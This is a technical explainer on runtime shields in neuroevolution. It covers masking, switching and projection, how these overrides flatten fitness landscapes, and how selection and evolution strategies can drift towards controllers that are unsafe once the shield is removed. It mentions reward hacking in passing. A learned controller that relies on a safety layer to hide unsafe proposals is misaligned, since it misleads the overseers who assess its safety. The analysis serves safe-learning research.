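# Runtime shields in neuroevolution: how overriding unsafe actions changes fitness, selection and the evolved policy

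## Neuroevolution, runtime shields, and a shielded rollout step by step

Neuroevolution searches for neural-network weights by variation and selection instead of backpropagation, the gradient method used to train most of today's networks. An experimenter starts with random networks, scores each on a task, keeps the better ones, alters them at random and scores the results again. In control tasks, such as balancing a pole or steering a vehicle, the network serves as a policy, or controller, that turns observations into actions. Its fitness is its score in a rollout, one run of the policy in its environment from the start of an episode to its end. A runtime shield is a component outside the policy that checks each action during the rollout and replaces or forbids it if it would be unsafe. Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance.

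People combine neuroevolution with runtime shields because evolution tries many bad controllers before it finds a good one. Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023), in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces*, bred populations of 30 small networks for up to 500 generations with one episode per network, or as many as 15,000 rollouts in a single search. The first 30 networks had random weights, and mutation kept producing poor performers in every later generation. A bad rollout in their simulated trials wasted only a little computing time, but one on a physical machine can destroy the machine. Robinette and colleagues say their motive is to avoid losing expensive hardware and injuring people working nearby.

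*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) places this danger among other ways evolved systems can cause accidents, using a list of five problems from earlier work on machine learning: a fitness function may fail to penalise side effects; evolution may maximise the score in a way nobody wanted (reward hacking); accurate judgements of behaviour may require too many resources to make for every candidate; the search itself may do damage (safe exploration); and the deployed policy may meet situations that never came up in training. Shields bear mainly on safe exploration. Lehman points out that even if the fitness function for an office-cleaning robot penalises every broken vase correctly, some robot has to break a vase before the penalty can affect selection, so improving the fitness function can't prevent that damage.

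Mutation adds to the risk, because even if a controller has behaved safely in a hundred trials, an arbitrary mutation of it is not guaranteed to be safe. Lehman notes that in some robotics domains, most mutations produce degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour.

The usual answer is to evolve in simulation and transfer the result to the real robot. But simulators can leave out the rare situations that matter most for safety, and experimenters often want to continue evolution after the transfer. In embodied evolution, the whole search takes place on physical robots. Experimenters in these cases build safeguards for each robot separately, and Lehman suspects that the failures along the way are rarely published. His proposed remedies include mutation operators that keep children close to their parents in behaviour, and trained models that block unsafe actions. He borrows the second idea from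 reinforcement learning (RL), the family of methods in which a single policy improves by trial, error and reward. Lehman lists three possible sources for the necessary knowledge of what is unsafe: an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of all the ways things go wrong, or an overseer who steps in during live trials. The shields that this literature mostly studies rely on the first.

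### Two ways to evolve a network

A genetic algorithm works on a population of genomes. A genome is the list of parameters that evolution varies, here the weights of a network, written θ. Robinette and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a toy problem in which a genome is ten numbers between 0 and 1 and fitness is their sum. The algorithm first pairs individuals at random and makes the higher scorer of each pair a parent, which is called tournament selection. In the example, one parent has genes .2 .4 .1 .6 .7 .3 .5 .4 .8 .9, which sum to 4.9, and another has .7 .2 .2 .3 .9 .5 .1 .6 .7 .3, which sum to 4.5. Crossover cuts both lists at the same two random points and joins the first parent's ends to the second parent's middle. The child's genes are .2 .4 .1 .3 .9 .5 .1 .6 .8 .9, which sum to 4.8. Mutation then changes each gene with some small probability. Here it changes the second gene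 from .4 to .7 and the sixth from .5 to .4, which raises the child's score to 5.0, higher than either parent's. The children replace the old population and the cycle repeats.

Crossover is optional. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm that keeps an archive of N networks, creates offspring by adding Gaussian noise to parents drawn at random from it, and retains the fittest N of the archive and offspring combined. In both versions, the algorithm uses fitness only to determine which of two genomes scored higher.

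An evolution strategy, in the form now common for neural networks, keeps one parameter vector instead of a population of lasting individuals. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) divides each update into three steps: perturb, score, combine. The algorithm draws n random directions ε₁, …, εₙ from a standard normal distribution, forms the perturbed networks θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation, and runs an episode with each to get its score Fᵢ. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, then move θ by the rule

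θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

where α is a learning rate. Directions that led to high scores get a large weight in the sum and pull θ towards themselves. Since the random directions average out to zero, a score common to all the perturbed networks moves θ nowhere in expectation, and only differences between scores count. What the rule climbs is the average score of the whole cloud of perturbed networks around θ, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a blurred version of the original fitness function. In practice they also replaced raw scores by ranks, so that one freak result could not dominate an update.

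Researchers now use both methods well beyond toy problems. Nisioti and colleagues evolved policies with a few hundred to more than a million parameters for locomotion, navigation and physics puzzles. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

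### What a shield consists of

A shield needs a safety condition, a model and a safe set. The safety condition is a yes-or-no test on the state of the system. In the cart-and-pole task of Robinette and colleagues, it can be as simple as "the cart's position lies between −1.5 and 1.5". *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) writes such conditions as inequalities φᵢ(s) ≥ 0 and calls the states that satisfy all of them the admissible set. The model takes a state s and an action a and returns the predicted next state f(s, a).

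These two are not yet enough. Picture a wheeled robot heading for a wall. At ten centimetres from the wall it has hit nothing, so its state is admissible, but if it is moving at two metres a second then no action can save it. The shield therefore needs the smaller set of states from which safety can be *maintained*. Control engineers call this a control-invariant safe set, and researchers who derive shields from game theory call it the winning region. Its defining property is that from every state in the set at least one action leads to another state in the set. (Hamilton and colleagues print a weaker condition, under which the next state need only be admissible. That secures one step and no more.)

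The method for finding the set depends on the system. For an environment with finitely many states, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a backward search. The search starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment, treated as an opponent, can force the system into one of these bad states whatever the policy does. When there are no more states to add, the remaining states form the winning region. The overview's example is a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, with the wind as the opponent. Even from a cell two or three moves away from a building, the wind may be able to force a crash. The search takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, which may be enormous for a realistic environment.

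For continuous systems, Hamilton and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit methods. An explicit shield uses a formula for the safe set. For example, if a robot can brake at 2 m/s², its stopping distance from speed v is v²/4, so the safe set contains the states in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/4. An implicit shield runs a simulation to check whether a trusted backup controller, taking over now, would keep the system admissible for the rest of the time horizon. Simulating at every step takes more computation, but the engineer doesn't have to derive the safe set, which is hard to do without being overly cautious.

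### Masking, switching and projecting

A shield that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones can respond to an unsafe action in several ways. Suppose the robot is 1.15 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2.0 m/s, with a control decision every tenth of a second, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The robot currently needs 1.0 m to stop, so it is inside the safe set. After the proposed action, it would be 0.94 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s and would need 1.21 m to stop, so the shield has to intervene.

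Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. It suits networks that score each of a few discrete actions. In the version of Robinette and colleagues, the mask holds a 1 for each safe action and a 0 for each unsafe one. The logarithm of the mask, 0 or minus infinity, is added to the network's scores, so an unsafe action can never be chosen. Suppose the robot can accelerate at 2, coast, brake at 1 or brake at 2, and the network scores these actions 3.1, 0.4, 1.2 and −0.5. Accelerating and coasting both fail the safety test, coasting by five centimetres. The mask leaves the two braking actions, and the robot brakes at 1 because the network scored that higher. With masking, the proposed action is the one the network would have chosen without the mask, which here is acceleration.

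Switching hands control to a backup controller, a simple trusted controller that an engineer has built for safety and that is usually worse at the task. Control engineers call the arrangement a simplex architecture. With a for the proposed action, ã for the executed one, b(s) for the backup controller's action and S for the safe set, the rule is

ã = a if f(s, a) ∈ S, and ã = b(s) otherwise.

Here the backup controller brakes at its maximum of 2 m/s², regardless of which action the network ranked second. Implementations differ in what they test. The switch in Robinette and colleagues' experiments checks whether the predicted next state meets the safety condition, not whether it lies in an invariant set. This check takes little computation, but it would let the robot get close to the wall at a speed from which it cannot stop in time.

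Projection changes the proposed action as little as safety permits. Hamilton and colleagues call a shield of this kind an active set-invariance filter and have it solve a small optimisation problem at every time step:

ã = argminᵤ ‖a − u‖ subject to BCᵢ(s, u) ≥ 0 for every i.

The variable u ranges over possible actions, and the barrier constraints BCᵢ rule out those that would take the state outside the safe set. For the robot, the safe action nearest to accelerating at 2 m/s² is braking at about 0.48 m/s², which leaves it at exactly the required distance from the wall. The same proposed action has thus led to three different executed actions and next states, depending on the shield's design.

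### From one time step to a fitness score

With the switching shield in place, the policy receives the observation (1.15 m, 2.0 m/s) at the start of that tenth of a second and proposes to accelerate. The shield's model predicts a state outside the safe set, so the shield discards the proposal and sends the backup controller's braking command to the motors. The robot advances 0.19 m and slows to 1.8 m/s. If the task rewards progress towards the wall at one point per metre, the environment computes a reward of 0.19 from the robot's actual movement, so the rejected acceleration does not affect it. A policy that had itself proposed to brake at 2 m/s² would have earned the same reward. This is an instance of action aliasing, in which several proposals lead to the same executed action.

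A rollout repeats this until the episode ends. With π_θ for the policy that genome θ encodes and r for the reward, the result is the shielded fitness

F_shielded(θ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, ãₜ), where ãₜ = shield(sₜ, π_θ(sₜ)) and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, ãₜ).

The real environment supplies the next state in this formula, and the shield's model only predicts it. Unshielded fitness is the same sum with the proposed action executed at every step. Shielded and unshielded fitness are equal if the shield accepts every action the policy proposes. Otherwise they can differ greatly, because a single replaced action sends the robot into a different state, where the policy receives different observations and proposes different actions from then on.

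At the end of a rollout, the search algorithm, whether a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy, receives a single number, the episode's total return. Salimans and colleagues designed their system to exchange little else. Each of up to 1,440 parallel workers ran episodes and sent the others only the scalar return, since shared random seeds let every worker reconstruct the others' perturbations. After a shielded episode of 200 steps, the algorithm therefore does not receive the 200 proposed actions or the number and timing of the shield's interventions. A controller that drove well by itself and one that steered at the wall until the shield took over may both score 8.3.

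This loss of information is avoidable. The shield must compare the proposed action with the executed one to work, so counting interventions takes almost no extra effort, and an experimenter can subtract a penalty for them from the fitness score. Robinette and colleagues did this by giving a negative reward whenever the safety mechanism triggered. But when fitness is just total reward, the record of interventions stays in the shield and selection does not use it.

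### Why an evolved controller needs no special shield

Engineers developed most of these shields for reinforcement learning or conventional control, but the shields work unchanged with evolution. A shield decides based on the current state and the proposed action, without using the network's weights or depending on how they were produced. The overview in *Communications of the ACM* also stresses that the safety specification is independent of the learning objective, so the designer can change the task without changing the shield. Masking requires slightly more than the other two designs because it needs the network's output scores, but every network that chooses among discrete actions has these.

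The search also doesn't require the shield to be differentiable. A switching rule is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in θ can make a proposed action unacceptable and alter the rest of the episode. A method that had to differentiate through the shield would get no useful derivative at the switch. Genetic algorithms need no derivative because they only compare total scores. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of the average score over perturbed parameters, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that this average has derivatives even where the fitness function is discontinuous.

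Shields are in one respect easier to combine with neuroevolution than with reinforcement learning (RL). Many RL algorithms learn from a record of single steps, each with an observation, an action and a reward. When a shield overwrites the action, someone has to decide which action to record, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a careless choice breaks the link between an action and its reward. Neuroevolution avoids this problem because it keeps no such record.

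As long as the shield corrects actions by fixed rules, the shield and environment together behave like a single environment in which dangerous commands have harmless effects. The overview uses this to show that learning algorithms which converge without a shield also converge with one. Evolution likewise optimises policies for the combined system. Fitness measures the controller and shield together, so it may be constant across whole regions of genomes, called plateaus, whose unshielded behaviour differs.

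### What the guarantee covers

With a correct model and a properly computed safe set, a shield can guarantee that no rollout violates the safety condition, whether the genome is random or refined. Testing controllers one by one could not provide this guarantee. Where planning for the worst case is too restrictive, designers use a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the chance of reaching a bad state within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because risk can accumulate over repeated actions. The overview describes a small system in which taking a certain risky action once meets the specification but taking it repeatedly does not, and a shield that evaluates each step separately allows the action every time. Evolution also runs many rollouts, so even if a 5 per cent bound did hold for each whole rollout, it would permit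 about 750 failures in a search of 15,000 rollouts.

Either guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the model wrongly classifies a state as harmless, the shield will let the system enter it, and if a camera mistakes a person for a shadow, verifying the components downstream won't help. Even a small error can make the robot crash. Suppose the floor is damp and the true braking limit is 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. From 2.0 m/s, the robot now needs 1.33 m to stop, but the shield still assumes 1.0 m and accepts the state at 1.15 m as safe. It orders full braking as soon as a proposed action would cross its safety limit, but the robot still hits the wall.

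## How a shield changes the fitness landscape

Even a shield with a perfect model changes the problem that evolution is solving. A fitness landscape combines each genome's fitness with the distances between genomes. Selection moves a population uphill, toward higher fitness. A shield changes the fitness of genomes but not the genomes themselves or the distances between them.

The unshielded fitness of genome θ is F₀(θ), and its shielded fitness is F_S(θ). Both are expected returns, averaged over starting states and random events such as gusts of wind.

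F_S depends on θ only through the executed actions. If two networks start in the same state, face the same random events, and propose different actions that the shield maps to the same one, they earn the same reward and reach the same next state. If their executed actions agree at every step, their returns are therefore equal, however much their proposals differ. This assumes that neither the reward nor the next observation depends on the proposal itself. An intervention penalty makes the reward depend on the proposal, so it can break such ties.

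Shielded fitness also leaves out how a network would act in states the shield keeps it from reaching. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe both effects in robots that learn to avoid one another with a projection shield. The shield hides the consequences of unsafe proposals and keeps near-collisions out of the training data. When they trained policies this way with soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes once the shield was off. These policies came from gradient training, and the figure counts collisions instead of return, but it suggests how differently the same weights can behave with and without a shield.

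### A vehicle and a ledge

In a hypothetical example with one parameter, θ, a vehicle stands 10 m from a ledge. Once per rollout, its controller proposes driving θ metres towards the ledge. Fitness is the distance covered, or 0 if the vehicle falls. The shield caps the drive at 9 m. Unshielded fitness is therefore θ up to the ledge and 0 beyond it, while shielded fitness is the smaller of θ and 9.

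| Proposed drive θ (m) | 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded fitness F₀ | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shielded fitness F_S | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the shield, the landscape has a cliff at 10 m, where fitness drops from 10 to 0. With the shield, fitness rises to 9 and stays there for every larger θ, so the cliff becomes a plateau. The controllers with θ = 9, 11 and 15 now tie, although the first is safe without the shield and the other two would drive off the ledge.

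The shield also reverses the ranking of the controllers that propose 8 m and 11 m. Without the shield, the 11 m controller falls and scores eight points less than the 8 m controller, but with the shield it scores one point more. Averaging over more rollouts doesn't undo the reversal, because the scores contain no noise and the shielded ranking is correct for the vehicle and shield together.

The safety margin also lowers the fitness earned by some safe actions. A proposal of 9.5 m is safe and would earn 9.5, but the shield cuts it to 9. Such margins are normal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) defines a safety check that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. With this kind of check, the plateau begins some way before the cliff it replaces.

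The reversal occurs because the reward in this task increases towards the danger. Suppose instead that the vehicle has to park at a spot 6 m away and that fitness is minus its distance from the spot. With the shield, the controller with θ = 8 then scores −2, and every controller with θ of 9 or more scores −3. The plateau now lies below the peak, and 8 outranks 11 with or without the shield, although 9 and 15 still tie under the shield.

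### Action aliasing

The cap at 9 m is a one-dimensional projection because it replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyzed projection in any number of dimensions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and coined the term action aliasing. They assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, one without dents or holes, so every proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

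Their lemma identifies which proposals the shield maps to the same executed action. The normal cone at a point u_b on the boundary of the safe set contains every direction n that points away from the set, meaning that nᵀ(v − u_b) ≤ 0 for every safe action v. The shield maps every unsafe proposal of the form u_b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to u_b. All of these proposals therefore earn the reward of u_b and lead to the same next state, no matter how far they are from the safe set.

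Suppose a robot has two motors, and commands between −1 and 1 are safe for each, so the safe set is a square. On the right-hand edge, the normal cone is a single direction, pointing right. The proposals (1.5, 0.2), (3, 0.2) and (40, 0.2) all become (1, 0.2), while (3, 0.6) becomes (1, 0.6). The shield removes the excess from the first motor's command and leaves the second motor's command unchanged. At the corner (1, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane, so (2, 5) and (30, 1.1) both become (1, 1). Projection flattens the landscape in the direction away from the safe set but keeps its slope along the boundary, except at corners. The ledge example has only one dimension, so every unsafe proposal there becomes 9.

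Markgraf and colleagues then compare treating the shield as part of the environment with treating it as the last layer of a policy that takes only safe actions in the original environment. They prove that the best achievable expected return is the same in both cases, given the convex safe sets and a safe action in every reachable state. In both cases, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the shield projects it to a safe action, and the reward and next state follow from that safe action. The core of the proof is that grouping the projection with the policy or with the environment changes none of the probabilities in this sequence. To convert a safe policy back into one that acts behind the shield, they choose, for each safe action, any proposal that projects to it.

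Since any such proposal will do, an optimal policy for the shielded environment may propose safe actions or wildly unsafe ones. The theorem equates two descriptions of shielded performance and places no limit on how bad F₀ can be at the optimum of F_S.

Much of the paper concerns policy gradients and does not apply to neuroevolution. Actor-critic algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each action, then update the policy by following the critic's gradient. Aliased proposals have equal value, so a perfect critic is flat in the direction of the normal cone, and its gradient does not move the policy back towards safety. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, they took 50 gradient steps on a learned critic, and the policy's proposals never entered the safe set. If the shield is instead a differentiable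 layer of the policy, the derivative of the projection is zero in the same direction. Several of their training runs with this type of shield and deterministic policies failed to converge.

Evolution uses neither a critic nor a derivative through the shield, so it has neither problem in that form. The lemma still applies, because it describes the shielded environment and not the learning algorithm. The two views also remain equal, and the chain argument holds for every genome, not just the best one. F_S is therefore the same function whether the experimenter treats the shield as part of the world or part of the controller.

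Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic can make learning easier, since its errors may leave a slope where the true values have none. But a search that scores actual rollouts has no critic errors to benefit from, and aliased proposals earn identical scores if the starting states and random events are the same. This is a deduction from the lemma, as their experiments used two gradient-based algorithms and no evolutionary one.

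### From actions to genomes

The lemma applies to one action in one state, but a genome determines the network's proposals in every state. A mutation that changes an overridden proposal will usually change some accepted ones too, which can change fitness. So a plateau among actions does not necessarily produce an equally wide plateau among genomes.

In one case study in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the evolution strategy CMA-ES tuned a network with 769 weights and biases and a single output. Suppose a network of this size acts for 200 steps from a fixed starting state, producing 200 outputs. To a first approximation, the 769 parameters can change in at least 569 independent directions without changing any of these outputs, so the fitness landscape has many flat directions even without a shield. If a backup controller overrides 20 of the steps, only 180 outputs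 still affect fitness, and the minimum number of flat directions rises to 589.

The shield adds only a few flat directions, along which changing the weights leaves fitness unchanged, but these few matter for safety. Along the original 569, the network proposes the same actions throughout the rollout. Along the new ones, its proposals differ only at the steps where the shield overrides them, and may range from slightly too fast to much too fast. Testing from many starting states reduces both counts. In the extreme case where a backup controller overrides the network at every step, fitness no longer depends on the weights, and small mutations in any direction may leave the score unchanged.

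### Plateaus and jumps under each type of shield

Masking, switching and projection can all keep the vehicle from falling, but they produce quite different landscapes. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant of switching that replaces an unsafe proposal with a random safe action, and its landscape is different again. The scores below come from simple arithmetic on the ledge example, with fitness again equal to the distance covered.

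| Shield | θ = 8 | θ = 9 | θ = 11 | θ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection to 9 m | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Backup controller that drives 5 m | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Backup controller that stays put | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random safe distance (average score) | 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rescaling of every proposal | 3.6 | 4.05 | 4.95 | 6.75 |

Projecting unsafe actions onto the safe set creates plateaus in the fitness landscape. When the safe set is convex, two proposals always project to actions at least as close together as the proposals themselves. The slope of the landscape can therefore change abruptly at the edge of the safe set, but fitness doesn't jump, provided that the dynamics, the reward and the safe set itself also change gradually from state to state. If the safe set has a hole, this guarantee fails. For a robot facing a pillar, a tiny change in the proposal can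 switch the nearest safe action from passing on the left to passing on the right.

Exact ties also require an exact projection. Solving the projection at every step can take a lot of computation when there are many action dimensions, so *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to approximate it. Such a filter would map two aliased proposals to nearly, but not exactly, the same action. The plateau would then have a slight slope, but this slope would reflect the filter's approximation errors, and there is no reason to expect it to lead towards safer proposals.

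Switching to a backup controller flattens the fitness landscape more than projection does, because every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same action. In the two-motor example, (3, 0.2) and (3, 0.6) now tie as well. The plateau can also last for many steps. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, a monitor hands control to a safe controller that brings the system back to a safe neighbourhood. If such a monitor runs during evolution, the network's proposals during the recovery don't affect its fitness.

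Switching to the backup controller also creates a jump in fitness at the edge of the plateau, and the jump's size and direction depend on how well the backup performs. If the backup drives only 5 m, fitness falls from 9 to 5 as soon as θ exceeds 9. If the backup stays put, the four controllers get exactly their unshielded scores without any of them falling, and 8 outranks 11 again. A poor backup thus restores part of the information that the shield removed, because it lowers the scores of controllers that need intervention. But 11 and 15 still tie, so a controller that barely needs help scores no better than one that is far from safe.

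A good backup can have the opposite effect. In the parking version of the task, the controller with θ = 8 scores −2. A controller with θ = 11 triggers the backup, which drives 5 m, stops a metre from the spot and scores −1. The unsafe proposal now scores higher because the backup is better at the task than the safe controller.

Random replacement penalizes interventions on average but makes fitness noisy. If the shield draws a distance uniformly between 0 and 9 m, every unsafe controller has an expected score of 4.5. But in a single rollout, a controller with θ = 11 outscores one with θ = 8 whenever the draw exceeds 8 m, which happens one time in nine.

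Masking discrete actions preserves more of the network's ranking of actions than a backup controller does. When the mask removes the top-ranked action, the executed action still depends on how the network ranked the others, so two networks that rank the same unsafe action first can earn different fitness scores. The mask discards how strongly the network favoured the unsafe action. For policies that choose at random, the formula of Krasowski and colleagues sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one. Suppose a policy gives an unsafe acceleration a probability of 0.90, gentle braking 0.08 and hard braking 0.02. Masking changes the braking probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. A policy with 0.10, 0.72 and 0.18 ends up with the same two probabilities, although it proposes the unsafe action a ninth as often. Where only one safe action remains, masking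 flattens the fitness landscape as much as a backup controller does.

The fitness landscape of a network with discrete actions already has jumps, because the executed action changes abruptly when one output overtakes another. Masking adds more jumps where a small change in the state makes an action unsafe and removes it from the available actions.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask that scales the full range of proposals to fit the safe range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so this example adds a second ledge 10 m behind the vehicle and allows proposals from −20 to 20 m. The shield multiplies every proposal by 0.45, which maps the range onto −9 to 9 m. Different proposals remain different, so this shield creates no plateau or jump in fitness. However, it ranks the controllers worse than any other shield in the table. Fitness now increases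 all the way to θ = 20, and the controller with θ = 15, which would fall without the shield, beats both safe controllers. Shielded fitness can therefore be a poor guide to unshielded fitness even when there are no ties.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning fits this picture, in which some interventions reduce fitness much more than others. Krasowski and colleagues trained five RL algorithms, with ten random seeds each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. On average, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, and its shield intervened much less often than the projection shield. One would expect this if an unsafe proposal loses a lot of reward when it is replaced at random but almost no reward when it is projected. But the paper notes that random replacement also makes the learner try a wider range of safe actions, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.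 In a study of energy systems that Krasowski and colleagues review, however, a fail-safe backup controller led to better performance than random safe actions. Hamilton and colleagues compared four shield designs and found switching with an explicit safe set the most conducive to learning.

A shield's effect on the fitness landscape depends partly on how a network is scored after the backup takes over. In an early neuroevolution experiment, *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller Using SAFE/LEARNING Controllers*, Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues evolved the 33 weights of a small network that balanced a rod on a simulated cart. A conventional controller took over whenever the cart moved more than 10 cm from the centre, the rod tilted more than 5.7 degrees, or either moved too fast. That controller balanced the rod well, so if scoring had continued after the switch,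 a very poor network that triggered it immediately would still have scored fairly well. Sazonov and colleagues instead stopped scoring at the switch and added a penalty for the time remaining, at a rate based on the largest possible displacement. Networks that kept control for longer therefore received smaller penalties, which gave the fitness landscape a slope where it would otherwise have been flat. The evolved networks kept the cart on average 49 per cent closer to its target than the conventional controller did, and the rod 21 per cent closer to upright. The experiment had no comparison run in which scoring continued under the backup, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the scoring rule.

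## How genetic algorithms and evolution strategies search a shielded landscape

A population on a plateau in the fitness landscape need not become unsafe. In the ledge example, every controller could keep proposing 9 m, which scores as well as any other proposal behind the projection shield and is safe without it. Whether the controllers keep doing so depends on how the search algorithm handles tied scores, which differs between genetic algorithms and evolution strategies.

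### Drift on a plateau

Suppose a tournament compares a controller that proposes 9 m with one that proposes 11 m. Both score 9, so the algorithm may break the tie at random or keep whichever it drew first, but neither choice depends on the genomes. Ranking has the same problem, since a sorted list puts tied genomes in an arbitrary order. Every genome on the plateau therefore has the same expected number of children.

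The population still changes through random drift, because some genomes happen to have several children and others have none. In a population of 30 with pairwise tournaments, no crossover and all scores tied, the most recent common ancestor of all 30 lived about 60 generations earlier, according to a standard result from population genetics. Robinette and colleagues ran populations of this size for up to 500 generations, long enough for one lineage to take over a tied population several times. How a lineage's controllers would behave without the shield doesn't affect whether it takes over.

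Mutation changes the lineage's θ as the lineage spreads. If each mutation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to θ, 16 successive mutations typically shift it by about 2 m. On the plateau, a child that proposes less than 9 m scores lower than its parent and tends to lose its tournaments, while a child that proposes more ties with its parent. The surviving lineages therefore wander towards larger proposals, and shielded fitness does not penalise them for passing the ledge.

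Selection can be unreliable even when controllers' scores differ slightly. If the score from one episode has noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, a controller that is better than another by 0.1 m on average wins a single-episode tournament against it only 53 per cent of the time. If each shield intervention lowers fitness only a little, selection may therefore be nearly as poor at telling controllers apart as it would be if interventions didn't lower fitness at all.

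### Survival of the flattest

The barrier also gives an advantage to lineages far from it. With a mutation size of 1 m, half the children of a genome at 9 m fall below the cap and lose fitness, compared with 2.3 per cent of the children of a genome at 11 m. Both parents have the same number of children, but more of the second parent's children keep the top score and reproduce. Wilke and Adami (2003) describe how selection generally pushes evolving populations towards regions where equally fit genomes are densest. On the shielded plateau, those regions lie away from the safe controllers.

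If mutations are frequent or large enough, this pressure can outweigh a difference in fitness, an effect known as survival of the flattest. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, studied it in self-copying computer programs. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from one ancestor, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. Programs adapted to high mutation rates copied themselves more slowly but withstood mutation better, as *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* recounts. When the two kinds competed, the slower ones won once the mutation rate was high enough. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating this as the opposite of survival of the fittest, because robustness is part of fitness at high mutation rates.

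A plateau created by a shield counts as flat because flatness depends only on how mutations affect fitness. *Quasispecies Made Simple* calls the set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype a neutral network, and notes that an inferior phenotype with a large neutral network can displace a superior one with a small network. With a shield, the phenotype under selection is the executed behaviour, so all genomes whose proposals lead to the same executed actions form one neutral network.

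The projection shield makes the flattest region especially easy to reach because its plateau is as high as any other part of the landscape, so a controller at 11 m loses no fitness by being robust. With the backup controller that drives only 5 m, the plateau lies four points below the best safe controllers, so selection favors them over controllers on the plateau. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a threshold mutation rate in such landscapes, below which a population can hold the higher, steeper peak and above which it ends up on the lower, flatter one.

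The flatter population doesn't always win. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations won all but one of their competitions against flat ones that copied themselves at comparable rates. Evidence from neural networks is thinner. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations and saw lethal mutations become rarer and neutral ones more common. But the genomes encoded the networks' architecture, and each network learned its weights from scratch by gradient descent, so the result may not apply to evolved weights.

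### Choosing the champion

A genetic algorithm ends with a population, but the experimenter usually wants one controller. Picking the highest scorer of the last generation is unreliable when each score comes from a single noisy episode. If 30 controllers are equally good and their scores carry normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be two standard deviations too high. On a plateau, this method picks the luckiest controller, whether or not it would be safe without the shield.

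Noise can also promote controllers that are clearly worse. With the shield that substitutes random safe distances, a controller at θ = 11 beats one at θ = 8 in one episode out of nine. If the final generation has 20 controllers at θ = 8 and ten at θ = 11, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of the ten scores above 8, in which case the search would select an unsafe controller as the best.

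Retesting fixes this case. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) retested networks for simulated walking robots in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. Their genetic algorithm scored each network by its average over five rollouts, then gave the top 20 another 100 rollouts each before choosing one. In the example, 100 rollouts would bring the average of every unsafe controller close to 4.5, far below 8. With the projection shield, however, the controllers at 9 m and 11 m would remain tied after any number of rollouts.

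### The slope an evolution strategy follows

An evolution strategy moves the centre of a cloud of perturbed copies to raise their average score. In the ledge example, each copy proposes θ + ε, where θ is the centre of the cloud and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution (σ = 1). Proposals below zero count as negative distance. The height of the bell curve at x is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x.

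With the projection shield, the average score is

J_S(θ) = E[min(θ + ε, 9)].

Now move the centre of the cloud to the right by a tiny distance h. Every copy below the cap gains h, and every copy above it gains nothing. The share of copies below the cap is the probability that ε is less than 9 − θ, so the slope is

J_S′(θ) = Φ(9 − θ).

Without the shield, the copies short of the ledge again gain h each, and their share is Φ(10 − θ). But the same move pushes a fraction hφ(10 − θ) of the copies over the ledge, where each of them loses its 10 points. The slope is therefore

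J₀′(θ) = Φ(10 − θ) − 10φ(10 − θ).

| Centre of the cloud θ (m) | 8 | 8.31 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with the shield | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Slope without the shield | 0.44 | 0.00 | −1.58 | −3.49 | −2.26 | −0.52 |

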